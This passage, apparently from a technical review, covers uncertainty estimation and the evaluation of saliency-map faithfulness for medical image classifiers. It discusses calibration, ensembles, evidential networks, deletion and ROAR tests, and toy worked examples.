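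With two categories, temperature scaling doesn't change which images have the lowest confidence, so a hospital that sends the least confident 10% of answers to a second doctor would send the same X-rays with or without it. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 uncertainty methods, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the ECE but was no better than the unscaled network at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested temperature scaling on networks that mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina and found that it didn't improve the choice of pixels to hand over to a person. A temperature chosen on one kind of image also may not suit others, such as the partly hidden images that occlusion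 produces.

More accurate networks can also be better calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 models from 16 families and found that vision transformers were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated, even after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models had a somewhat higher ECE on ordinary images, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' 2017 result. More pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. The 2017 result is therefore a good reason to check a network's confidence, but it doesn't show that every modern network is overconfident.

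### Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training images about equally well. If these sets produce different predictions for a new image, the training images don't determine its label. Softmax probabilities can't show this disagreement because they are computed from only one set of weights.

A Bayesian neural network treats the weights *w* as uncertain. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights, and the training data *D* turn this into a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction averages over the posterior:

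*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation, variational inference, learns a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of learned parameters. For each image, the program draws perhaps 30 sets of weights, runs the network with each and averages the probabilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the true posterior, but it takes a great deal of computation. A Laplace approximation takes much less, because it fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network, often only those in the last layer. When it covers only the last layer, it leaves out any uncertainty about the features that earlier layers extract.

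In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) attribute the disappointing results of variational networks to narrow sampling. The sampled weights all lie near one solution, although quite different solutions would also fit the data, so the method underestimates uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one ordinary network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Normally all units are on when the network classifies a new image. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random and runs the image through the network many times, typically 25 to 100. Training takes no more computation than usual, but 50 runs per image take 50 times as much as one.

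Dropout runs share their weights, so they tend to resemble one another. If we apply dropout to the first member of the toy ensemble, with weights of 2, 1 and 0, it can remove B's weight of 1 but cannot produce the second member's weight of −1. The dropout rate affects both how the network trains and how much the runs vary, so the reported uncertainty partly reflects a setting the developer chose. Maganti got better results on retinal vessels without dropout by using test-time augmentation, which compares the network's outputs for six flipped and rotated copies of each image. The chance that a wrong pixel had a higher uncertainty score than a correct one was 0.881 with test-time augmentation and 0.722 with 30 dropout runs, which took about three times as long.

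Each member of a deep ensemble starts training from its own random weights and shares none with the others, so the members can reach quite different solutions. Nothing is random at prediction time, when the program averages the members' probabilities. Ensembles commonly have five members, so they need five times as much training, storage and computation per image as a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard for calibration and for recognising unfamiliar images, but add that their advantage shrinks once the members themselves are calibrated. Versions that save resources by sharing most of their weights can lose the benefit. In one of these, BatchEnsemble, the members were nearly identical.

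On ImageNet, the extra computation that ensembles and dropout need made little difference to how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods, including these two, scored within 0.014 of a single ordinary network on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. An ensemble also can't reveal a mistake that all its members share, such as relying on rulers to recognise malignant skin lesions.

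### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the true probability of each label given the image, for instance because the X-ray is blurred or two diseases look alike. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and we expect it to shrink with more training data. The distinction matters because a second X-ray might help if the first is blurred, while a specialist might recognise a disease that is clear in the image but was rare in the training data.

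The most common way to calculate the two parts uses entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H(*p*) = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two categories, entropy runs from 0 when one is certain to 0.693 when each has a probability of 50%. For an ensemble of *M* members with average probabilities *p̄*,

H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ H(*p*ₘ) + mutual information.

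The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, the mutual information, counts as epistemic uncertainty and measures how much we would expect to learn about the label by finding out which member's weights were right.

The three toy members give disease probabilities of 0.953, 0.731 and 0.881. Their entropies are 0.191, 0.582 and 0.365 nats, which average 0.379. The average probability is 0.855, and its entropy, 0.414 nats, is the total uncertainty. Of this, 0.379 is aleatoric and 0.035 is epistemic. The epistemic part comes entirely from the members' disagreement over patch B.

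If one member gives 99% and another 1%, the average is 50% and the total uncertainty is 0.693. Each member has an entropy of only 0.056, so the remaining 0.637 is epistemic. If both give 50%, the total is again 0.693, but all of it is aleatoric. However, members may all give 50% because the image is unlike anything in the training data, and the formula would still give an epistemic uncertainty of zero. The "aleatoric" figure is only the average of the members' own entropies, so in the toy example it would be 0.379 even if the image were sharp and any radiologist could read it.

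A single number also doesn't show which categories the members disagree about. Toure and Stephens (2026) approximate the mutual information as a sum with one term per category, Var(*p*ₖ)/(2*p̄*ₖ), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. Dividing by the average probability keeps the terms for rare categories from becoming negligible. They used the terms for sight-threatening grades of diabetic retinopathy to decide which photographs to pass to a doctor. Among the remaining photographs, their measure of dangerous grades misclassified as safe was 34.7% lower than when they used mutual information.

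### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to express both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. Instead of logits for a softmax, it outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ, zero or more, for each of *K* categories. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With

*S* = Σₖ (*e*ₖ + 1),

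the expected probability of category *k* is (*e*ₖ + 1)/*S*, and the vacuity, or lack of evidence, is

*u* = *K*/*S*.

With three categories and no evidence, *S* = 3 and *u* = 1, and each category has a probability of one third. With evidence of (10, 10, 0), *S* = 23 and *u* is about 0.13. The first two categories each have a probability of 48% and the third has 4%. A doctor could not rely on the top category in either case, because the first has no evidence and the second has strong evidence for two conflicting diagnoses. The vacuity *u* is therefore not the probability of an error, and someone who looked only at the 0.13 would miss the conflict.

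Training an evidential network takes about as much computation as training an ordinary one, but the right amount of evidence is hard to determine. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not reward a network for estimating epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Training images are labelled only with a class, so there is no correct amount of evidence to compare with the output. Developers add a penalty to control how much evidence the network assigns. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the results are sensitive to the choice of penalty, and that basic evidential networks tend to be overconfident on images far from the training data.

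Supporters of evidential networks can point to newer designs and some good results. Prior networks also train on out-of-distribution images, to learn to assign them little evidence. Posterior networks estimate how densely the training images cluster around a new image's features, and assign less evidence where they are sparse. Both designs address the overconfidence more directly than the proof, since neither has a true amount of evidence to learn from. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, evidential networks were considerably better than the other methods at separating right answers from wrong ones. But they classified fewer images correctly, and the advantage disappeared in comparisons at similar accuracy.

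### The dispute over separating the two kinds

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether the entropy formula produces two different measurements. For all 12 methods they could apply it to on ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic scores ranked the images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is inevitable because ambiguous images are also underrepresented in ImageNet's training data, but they estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. They concluded that the formula fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and suggested combining two unrelated methods instead. For example, the entropy of an ordinary network and a score based on distance from the training images had a correlation of only 0.15.

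de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object in the 2026 version of their paper that correlation is the wrong test. If blurred images also tend to be rare ones, two accurate scores should rise together. They instead changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. Training on as little as 1% of the images should raise only the epistemic score, and randomly swapping training labels should raise only the aleatoric score.

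Their ImageNet ensemble passed half of this test. The epistemic score hardly followed the drop in accuracy caused by label noise, with a correlation of 0.015. But the aleatoric score, which should have stayed constant, followed the changes caused by dataset size almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.947. The separation was much worse when all three members of another ensemble started from the same pretrained weights. Mucsányi and colleagues had used pretrained networks, which may explain part of the disagreement. The effect of pretrained weights is also a practical concern, since developers with few medical images often start from them.

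In image segmentation, *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) compares 19 combinations of methods on three datasets and finds that deep ensembles perform best and mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty least. Together with the ImageNet result, this is decent evidence that an ensemble trained from scratch can produce a useful epistemic score. But de Jong and colleagues tested averages over whole datasets, so a doctor still can't assume that the split is right for a particular X-ray.

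Some researchers doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are well defined. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a model that has narrowed the possibilities to two. Either the disease is certainly present or it is certainly absent. The model's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under the entropy formula, because the two possibilities disagree completely, but close to its minimum under a definition that counts the remaining possibilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, accept the entropy terms as estimates of how uncertainty would change with unlimited data, but warn that they can be very inaccurate.

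Young proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data can reduce, can contradict the usual formula for it. In a medical version of the example, all the training images might come from one hospital, where the labels are as random as coin flips. At a second hospital, either every patient is ill or every patient is healthy, with equal probability. For a patient there, the mutual information is 0.693 nats, so the formula classes all the uncertainty as epistemic. But whether more data can reduce it depends on where the data come from. A million more images from the first hospital would not reduce it, while a single labelled image from the second would remove it entirely.

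Young also shows that an ensemble's disagreement can depend more on how its members were trained than on how much uncertainty remains given the data. Under one kind of training, disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays high. Under another, it reflects only the randomness of the starting weights, and the developer sets its scale. The proofs cover idealised cases, but they are a reason not to treat low disagreement as proof that a network was trained on enough data.

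### Unfamiliar images

Uncertainty estimates would be most valuable on out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those in the training data. Minderer and colleagues found that blur, pixelation and similar damage generally worsened both accuracy and calibration, though calibration declined more slowly in vision transformers than in most other model families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on damaged ones. Temperature scaling helps little on out-of-distribution images because it corrects confidence only for images like those used to fit it.

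Detecting that an image is unfamiliar is a separate task. When Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with damaged ones, the best method measured how far an image's features lay from those of the training images. But it was the only method tuned on the same types and severity of damage, and its advantage vanished at the next level of severity. Another distance-based method, DDU, came last, although Gillis and Trappenberg rate methods of its kind among the best. They base that rating largely on tests with entirely different image collections, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. A method that detects such large differences may still fail to flag smaller ones, such as slight blur in an X-ray.

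A network's uncertainty may help to find its mistakes even when the network doesn't recognise that an image is damaged. On ImageNet, the most severe damage cut accuracy to below 25%, yet uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection of tiny photographs, the separation got worse as accuracy fell. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety explains the difference. If so, CIFAR-10 may be the better guide to small medical collections. Maganti's results on retinal vessels are more encouraging. On photographs from two other collections, the outlines were less accurate, but the chance that a wrong pixel had a higher uncertainty score than a correct one stayed above 0.83.

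Some methods barely respond to noise even when given its level. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) built networks that receive a noise level along with each input. On a toy dataset of points in a plane, ensembles and Flipout (a form of variational inference) became less certain as the given noise level rose, while the output of Monte Carlo dropout hardly changed.

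## Testing whether a saliency map is faithful

When two methods give different heatmaps for the same X-ray, researchers have no record of what the network used, so they have to test the heatmaps indirectly. They scramble the network's weights to see whether the heatmap changes, hide the regions the heatmap marks to see whether the network's answer changes, or set up a task in which only one part of the image reveals the answer and see whether the heatmap marks that part. Each of these tests can fail a faithful heatmap or pass an unfaithful one.

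### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap that explains a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained networks, including a large ImageNet CNN, with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original, using measures such as the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local patterns of two images and equals 1 if they are identical.

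The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially as the weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. The same was true of the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, which had helped online workers name the right object in Selvaraju and colleagues' study. With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the signs of the attributions soon became unrelated to the original signs, but the outline of a photographed bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network computes.

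Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it labels new ones no better than chance. Its guided backpropagation maps still marked plausible parts of handwritten digits. An edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without using any network, produced images very similar to some of the heatmaps. So a dermatologist who sees the border of a lesion highlighted can't tell from the map alone whether the highlighting depends on the network at all.

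*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects to the choice of images in the test that compares heatmaps from trained and random networks. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in a picture, both networks may respond to the digit, and two similar heatmaps may both be correct. When Yona and Greenfeld used images containing several objects, guided backpropagation maps differed clearly between trained and random networks.

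*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports two more problems with the test. First, SSIM depends on how the two maps vary together. Two maps of unrelated random speckle have an SSIM close to 0, which the test treats as an excellent result, so it favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient. Second, scrambling from the output end leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. In one such network, the logits before and after scrambling a layer were still clearly correlated.

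These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They don't fully rule out a problem with guided backpropagation, because once every weight is random, no intact early layers remain to explain why its maps stay similar. Only Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies then, and it depends on the images.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revisions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages the heatmaps of 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison. This lowered the scores of gradient methods most, but the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Such noise therefore seems to explain only a small part of the original result.

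The other revision compares the trained network with a completely random one and calculates

*q* = (H(random network's map) − H(trained network's map)) / H(trained network's map),

where H is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions. A faithful map should become more disordered when the network does, so *q* should be positive. An increase from 2 to 2.5 nats, for example, gives *q* = 0.25. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, which reverses the 2018 verdict. The result can depend on the number of bins in the histogram.

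Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests themselves, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One of the two revisions scored highest in all 16 settings, but sometimes by a tiny margin, and no score exceeded 0.74. Every heatmap method they tried gave at least somewhat different results when the weights changed. The weight test is therefore most useful as a pass-or-fail check that can expose a method that only detects edges in the image. Passing shows that a heatmap depends on the network, but not that it marks the right pixels.

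### Deletion and insertion

Deletion leaves the network alone and changes the image. It hides the patches in order of their attributions, highest first, and records the logit after each step:

Deletion = Σᵢ *z*(image with the top *i* patches replaced).

Deletion hides the highest-scoring patches first and sums the logit over the steps. If the heatmap ranked the patches well, the logit falls quickly and the sum is small. Insertion starts with the whole image hidden and restores the highest-scoring patches first, so a good heatmap gives a large sum. Many studies use the probability instead of the logit and report the area under the curve.

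Both tests need a fill-in, and the choice of fill-in can determine which heatmap scores better. In the first toy model, with weights of 2, 1 and 0, suppose patches A, B and C now have intensities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, so the logit is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8. Map 1 is gradient times input, which gives (1, 0.8, 0) and ranks A first. Map 2 is occlusion with a blur strong enough to give the hidden patch the image's average intensity of 0.5. Blurring A changes nothing, because its intensity is already 0.5, while blurring B lowers the logit by 0.3. Map 2 is therefore (0, 0.3, 0) and ranks B first. We break the tie between A and C by hiding A before C.

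| Heatmap and order of removal | Fill-in | Logit after one patch | After two | After three | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1: A, B, C | Black | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Map 2: B, A, C | Black | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Map 1: A, B, C | Blurred | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Map 2: B, A, C | Blurred | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Map 1 scores better with black and Map 2 scores better with blur, although the model and image are the same, because each map does better when the test uses the comparison it was built on. Map 1 correctly describes how each patch contributes compared with a black patch, and Map 2 does the same compared with a grey one.

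Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) treat linear models more generally in *Back to the Baseline*. When the test replaces pixels with black, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion all achieve the best possible deletion score. If the test instead adds random noise to the pixels, the best order in which to alter them depends only on the weights, which the plain gradient gives, and not on each pixel's brightness.

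They found the same instability in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using more than 15 heatmap methods and 11 fill-ins such as black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' deletion ranking varied widely with the fill-in, so a developer could make a favoured method look better by choosing a fill-in that suits it.

The insertion ranking was much steadier, but apparently for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured the distance between the features of each altered image and those of the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images very far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. Insertion may therefore mostly measure how quickly a heatmap restores something the network can recognise.

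### Fill-ins, ROAR and ROAD

Like occlusion, these tests can mislead because an image with half its pixels blacked out is out-of-distribution. The predicted probability of pneumonia may fall because of the black squares rather than the lost evidence. Recalibrating the classifier for partly hidden images can partly fix this, as can replacing the hidden pixels with something better than black.

A good fill-in should remove information without making the image unfamiliar. Among the standard fill-ins Picard and colleagues tried, those that removed more information also made the images more unfamiliar. The ResNet-50 also confidently assigned a category to images made entirely of some of these fill-ins, so those weren't neutral. Picard and colleagues propose generating a fill-in for each network by searching for an image that brings the inputs to the network's last layer as close to zero as possible.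 These fill-ins gave a better compromise than the standard ones, though the search can't guarantee the best image.

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) includes the fill-in in the training images so that it isn't new to the network at test time. As *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure, the researcher computes a heatmap for every training image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels and trains a new network on the altered images. If the heatmaps marked the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the old one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that the original ROAR study found that several heatmap methods did about as well as a random ranking of the pixels.

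But the heatmaps were meant to explain the old network, not the new one. Suppose the old network relied only on patch A, although patch B shows the same disease. A faithful heatmap marks A. With A gone, the new network learns to use B and stays just as accurate, so ROAR counts the faithful heatmap as a failure. The new network can also learn the diagnosis from the position of the holes, for example if they fall low in the lung for pneumonia and over the heart for an enlarged heart. ROAR also needs a lot of computation, since it trains new networks for each method and each amount of removal. And it can only score a method as a whole, not an individual patient's heatmap.

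ROAD, or RemOve And Debias, keeps the original network and replaces each hidden pixel with a value interpolated from its neighbours. This makes the holes harder to see and avoids retraining. But because the fill-in comes from the same image, it may put back the evidence it was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues illustrate this problem more generally with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A realistic fill-in replaces hidden snow with more snow. It also replaces a hidden dog with snow, which adds evidence for "husky".

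### Planted features

Another approach is to design the task so that we know what the heatmap should mark. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. A faithful heatmap should mark the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, even on the same image. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both did so in the examples shown.

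A harder version of the test used two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the photograph that belonged to a group of five categories, which included espresso but not baboon. Both methods marked only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but marked both photographs for a network without this training.

These results support guided backpropagation, but the known answer is only rough. We know that the network needed the espresso, but not whether it used the cup, the foam or the colour. The network was also only about 77% accurate on the pairs, so it may sometimes have used the wrong photograph. When it did, a faithful heatmap should mark that photograph.

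Planted tasks are also limited by their simplicity. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create images with known heatmaps, based on puzzles used to test human visual reasoning. They could do this only for very simple models, and the results didn't predict how the same heatmap methods and tests behaved on more complex ones. Although a method that fails to find a rectangle is suspect, finding one is weak evidence that the method can explain a diagnosis of early pneumonia.

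### Testing heatmaps of breast MRI scans

Poolpol and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. A pretrained vision transformer extracts features from each two-dimensional slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines them. They used 792 of the 1,022 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier was only moderately good, with 57% accuracy, and it found 53% of the malignant cases.

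The researchers hid the patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the confidence curve. They used three ordinary fill-ins: black and white values far outside the normal range, and the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth option, attention masking, is only possible in transformers. It excludes the hidden patches from the attention calculation, so that they pass no information to the others and need no replacement. These are the deletion scores of four of the methods, where lower is better:

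| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM, which weights attention by gradients | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The test is almost useless when removed patches are replaced with black. A network that gave every scan the same three probabilities would score about 0.333, because the score averages over three categories and their probabilities add up to 1. Even random removal scores close to this, which suggests that black patches disrupt the prediction wherever they are. Attention masking separates the good heatmaps from random removal much more clearly.

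Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the fill-in, but this dependence appears weaker for the best methods in their results. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout rank in the top two with every fill-in, and their confidence intervals overlap each time. Which of the two ranks first also depends on how much of the curve is included. With attention masking, Grad-CAM has the better insertion score (0.637 against 0.621), but rollout has the better deletion score over the first 30% of patches (0.110 against 0.117).

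Plain attention rollout is at a disadvantage in such comparisons because it can't tell categories apart. For a fairer test, the researchers averaged the gradient methods' maps over all three categories to remove the category information. Grad-CAM's deletion score then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than plain rollout's 0.413 and not far from the 0.512 of random removal. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using category information.

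All the category-specific methods marked the lesion in the malignant case that the study illustrates, but their scores over the whole test set differed considerably. Their agreement on the lesion was therefore a poor guide to which method was more faithful. The study covers a single network and a small test set, and Poolpol and colleagues leave open whether the ranking would hold for a better classifier.

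### Testing heatmaps of mammograms

In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested whether heatmaps locate cancers less accurately in dense breasts. Dense tissue can hide lesions because it looks white on a mammogram, as many lesions do. The audit used 1,345 mammograms, 632 of them from dense breasts, with malignant lesions outlined by radiologists. Jaheen trained 15 classifiers, five for each of three CNN designs, to tell malignant from benign lesions, and tested each mammogram on classifiers that had not been trained on that patient's images.

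The audit scored Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion maps in two ways. A map scored a hit if its brightest point lay within 5 mm of the lesion. The energy lift compared the average attribution per pixel in the lesion with that in the rest of the breast:

energy lift = log₂(attribution per pixel in lesion / attribution per pixel elsewhere).

A map with attribution spread evenly over the breast scores 0, and each extra bit doubles the ratio.

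Grad-CAM's brightest point hit 58% of lesions in non-dense breasts but only 44% in dense ones. The energy lift was also lower in dense breasts, by 0.86 bits for Grad-CAM, 0.62 for Integrated Gradients and 1.27 for occlusion. This was partly because more of the cancers in dense breasts were calcifications, clusters of tiny calcium specks, which all the methods marked less well than solid lumps. After Jaheen adjusted for this and other differences between the cases, the gap shrank to 0.15 bits for Grad-CAM and 0.56 for occlusion, while Integrated Gradients did slightly better in dense breasts. Only the occlusion gap was statistically significant, and it came mainly from one of the three CNN designs. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between heatmap methods, no gap was significant.

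A gap could come from the image, the classifier or the heatmap method, and Jaheen used several controls to separate them. One control was a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a strongly blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. This map's energy lift was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there are less conspicuous. All three heatmap methods had larger unadjusted gaps than this map, but after correction for multiple tests, only occlusion's gap was significantly larger.

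Networks with random weights were another control. Their maps showed no density gap with Grad-CAM on any classifier, or with Integrated Gradients on the one design tested, so the gap depended on what the networks had learned. Comparing a specific finding with and without training is a better use of Adebayo and colleagues' idea than ranking methods by how much their maps change.

To test faithfulness, Jaheen used ROAD to hide between 1% and 20% of the breast and calculated the symmetric relevance gain:

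gain = drop when hiding the highest-scoring pixels first − drop when hiding the lowest-scoring pixels first.

The drops are measured in the calibrated logit and averaged over five amounts of removal. The subtraction helps because some images lose their classification easily whichever pixels are removed. An uninformative map should score about 0. Between 94% and 99% of the maps scored above 0, so most contained at least some correct information about what the classifier used, though a score above 0 doesn't require much. Picard and colleagues also found that rankings by symmetric relevance gain still varied with the fill-in.

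Finally, Jaheen measured lesion-specific reliance, which needs no heatmap. The program fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and records the drop in the calibrated logit. It then subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The result was 0.34 lower in dense breasts, and 0.24 lower after an exploratory adjustment for differences between cases. The classifiers apparently relied less on the lesions in dense breasts, so a faithful heatmap should have marked those lesions less strongly. But the filled-in tissue may have looked more like the original lesion in dense breasts, which could also have made the drop smaller.

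A radiologist's outline therefore can't show whether a heatmap is faithful. It marks where the disease is, and the network may have used something else, such as the ruler in the skin lesion example. An unfaithful heatmap may also overlap the lesion just because lesions are often conspicuous or tend to occur in the same places. Jaheen cites work in which a map of typical lesion locations, which contains no information about any network, overlapped the outlines better than trained classifiers' heatmaps did. Overlap measures plausibility, and it is evidence about faithfulness only if a separate test shows that the network relied on the outlined area.

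### Do the tests agree?

Tomsett and colleagues checked whether different tests of faithfulness agreed on four saliency methods and an edge detector, using a small CNN and 10,000 tiny photographs. When they hid the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input or SHAP ranked best, depending on what replaced the hidden pixels. When they hid the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should leave the network's answer intact if the map is good, the ranking roughly reversed and the edge detector came near the top. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information that the network uses.

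The two orders of removal also disagreed about individual images. The drops they produced had positive correlations of 0.11 to 0.77, depending on the heatmap method, so a map with a large drop for the highest-scoring pixels, which is good, tended to have a large drop for the lowest-scoring pixels too, which is bad. This is probably because some images show a large drop whichever pixels are removed, an effect that symmetric relevance gain is meant to subtract.

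Each test also ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means no more agreement than chance, no test scored above 0.48. So a test that correctly identifies the best method on average may still be a poor guide to the best heatmap for a particular patient. The experiment used only one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that such tests can be unreliable. In later work by Binder and colleagues, the ranking also depended on the test. When they hid regions with blur, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient methods that had beaten them in the weight test.

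Some disagreement between the tests is reasonable because they detect different faults. Random speckle does well in the weight randomisation test but should do badly in deletion. An edge detector fails weight randomisation but may do well when the lowest-scoring pixels are deleted first. Passing several tests with different weaknesses is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than a high score on one. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) sensibly uses deletion, insertion and weight randomisation together to check Grad-CAM maps of a small CNN that recognises hand signs, and concludes that the CNN's predictions follow the signing hand.

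Kibria and Lafond scored faithfulness and overlap separately when they compared two ways of training a transformer to recognise birds. The network first trained to write captions was more affected by losing high-scoring regions, and its heatmaps overlapped better with the labelled parts of the birds. The network trained only to classify was slightly less affected by losing low-scoring regions, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

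The problems with the tests carry over from CNNs to transformers better than the rankings do. Picard and colleagues repeated their experiment on a vision transformer and found that deletion depended on the fill-in as much as before, while insertion was less stable than on the ResNet-50. Transformers also have skip connections, so Binder and colleagues' objection to scrambling only some of the layers should apply to them too. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomising the weights of a transformer designed to be interpretable strongly changed its heatmaps. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about heatmaps for ordinary transformers.

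Rankings of heatmap methods are harder to transfer between CNNs and transformers. HiResCAM keeps details that Grad-CAM averages away, yet Grad-CAM did better on the breast MRI transformer. Neither rollout nor attention masking has a direct equivalent in a CNN. Attention masking is a cleaner way to hide patches in a transformer, but the network may never have learned to classify a scan with half its patches missing.

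## Mathematical limits on what saliency maps can show

Researchers can only test a real network's heatmaps indirectly, but they can check the heatmap of a model with two or three input patches against the model's formula. Such small models are enough to prove that even a correctly computed heatmap can mislead.

### A term that softmax ignores

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what this means for heatmaps. If we add the same function *g* of the image to every logit, the probabilities stay the same because exp(*g*) cancels:

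exp(*z*ᵢ + *g*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ + *g*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of *g*, which can be anything.

To see this in the first toy model, we give "healthy" its own logit, fixed at 0, and then add 10 times the intensity of patch C to both logits. All three patches have an intensity of 1.

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Disease logit | 2*x*_A + *x*_B = 3 | 2*x*_A + *x*_B + 10*x*_C = 13 |
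| Healthy logit | 0 | 10*x*_C = 10 |
| Probability of disease | 95% | 95% |
| Gradient of disease logit | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 10) |
| Gradient of disease logit minus healthy logit | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Gradient of probability | (0.090, 0.045, 0) | (0.090, 0.045, 0) |

The two models give the same probabilities for every image, yet the altered model's heatmap peaks at C, which has no effect on the diagnosis. The gradient correctly describes the disease logit, which does depend on C. Occlusion with black, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and Shapley values would also give C a score of 10.

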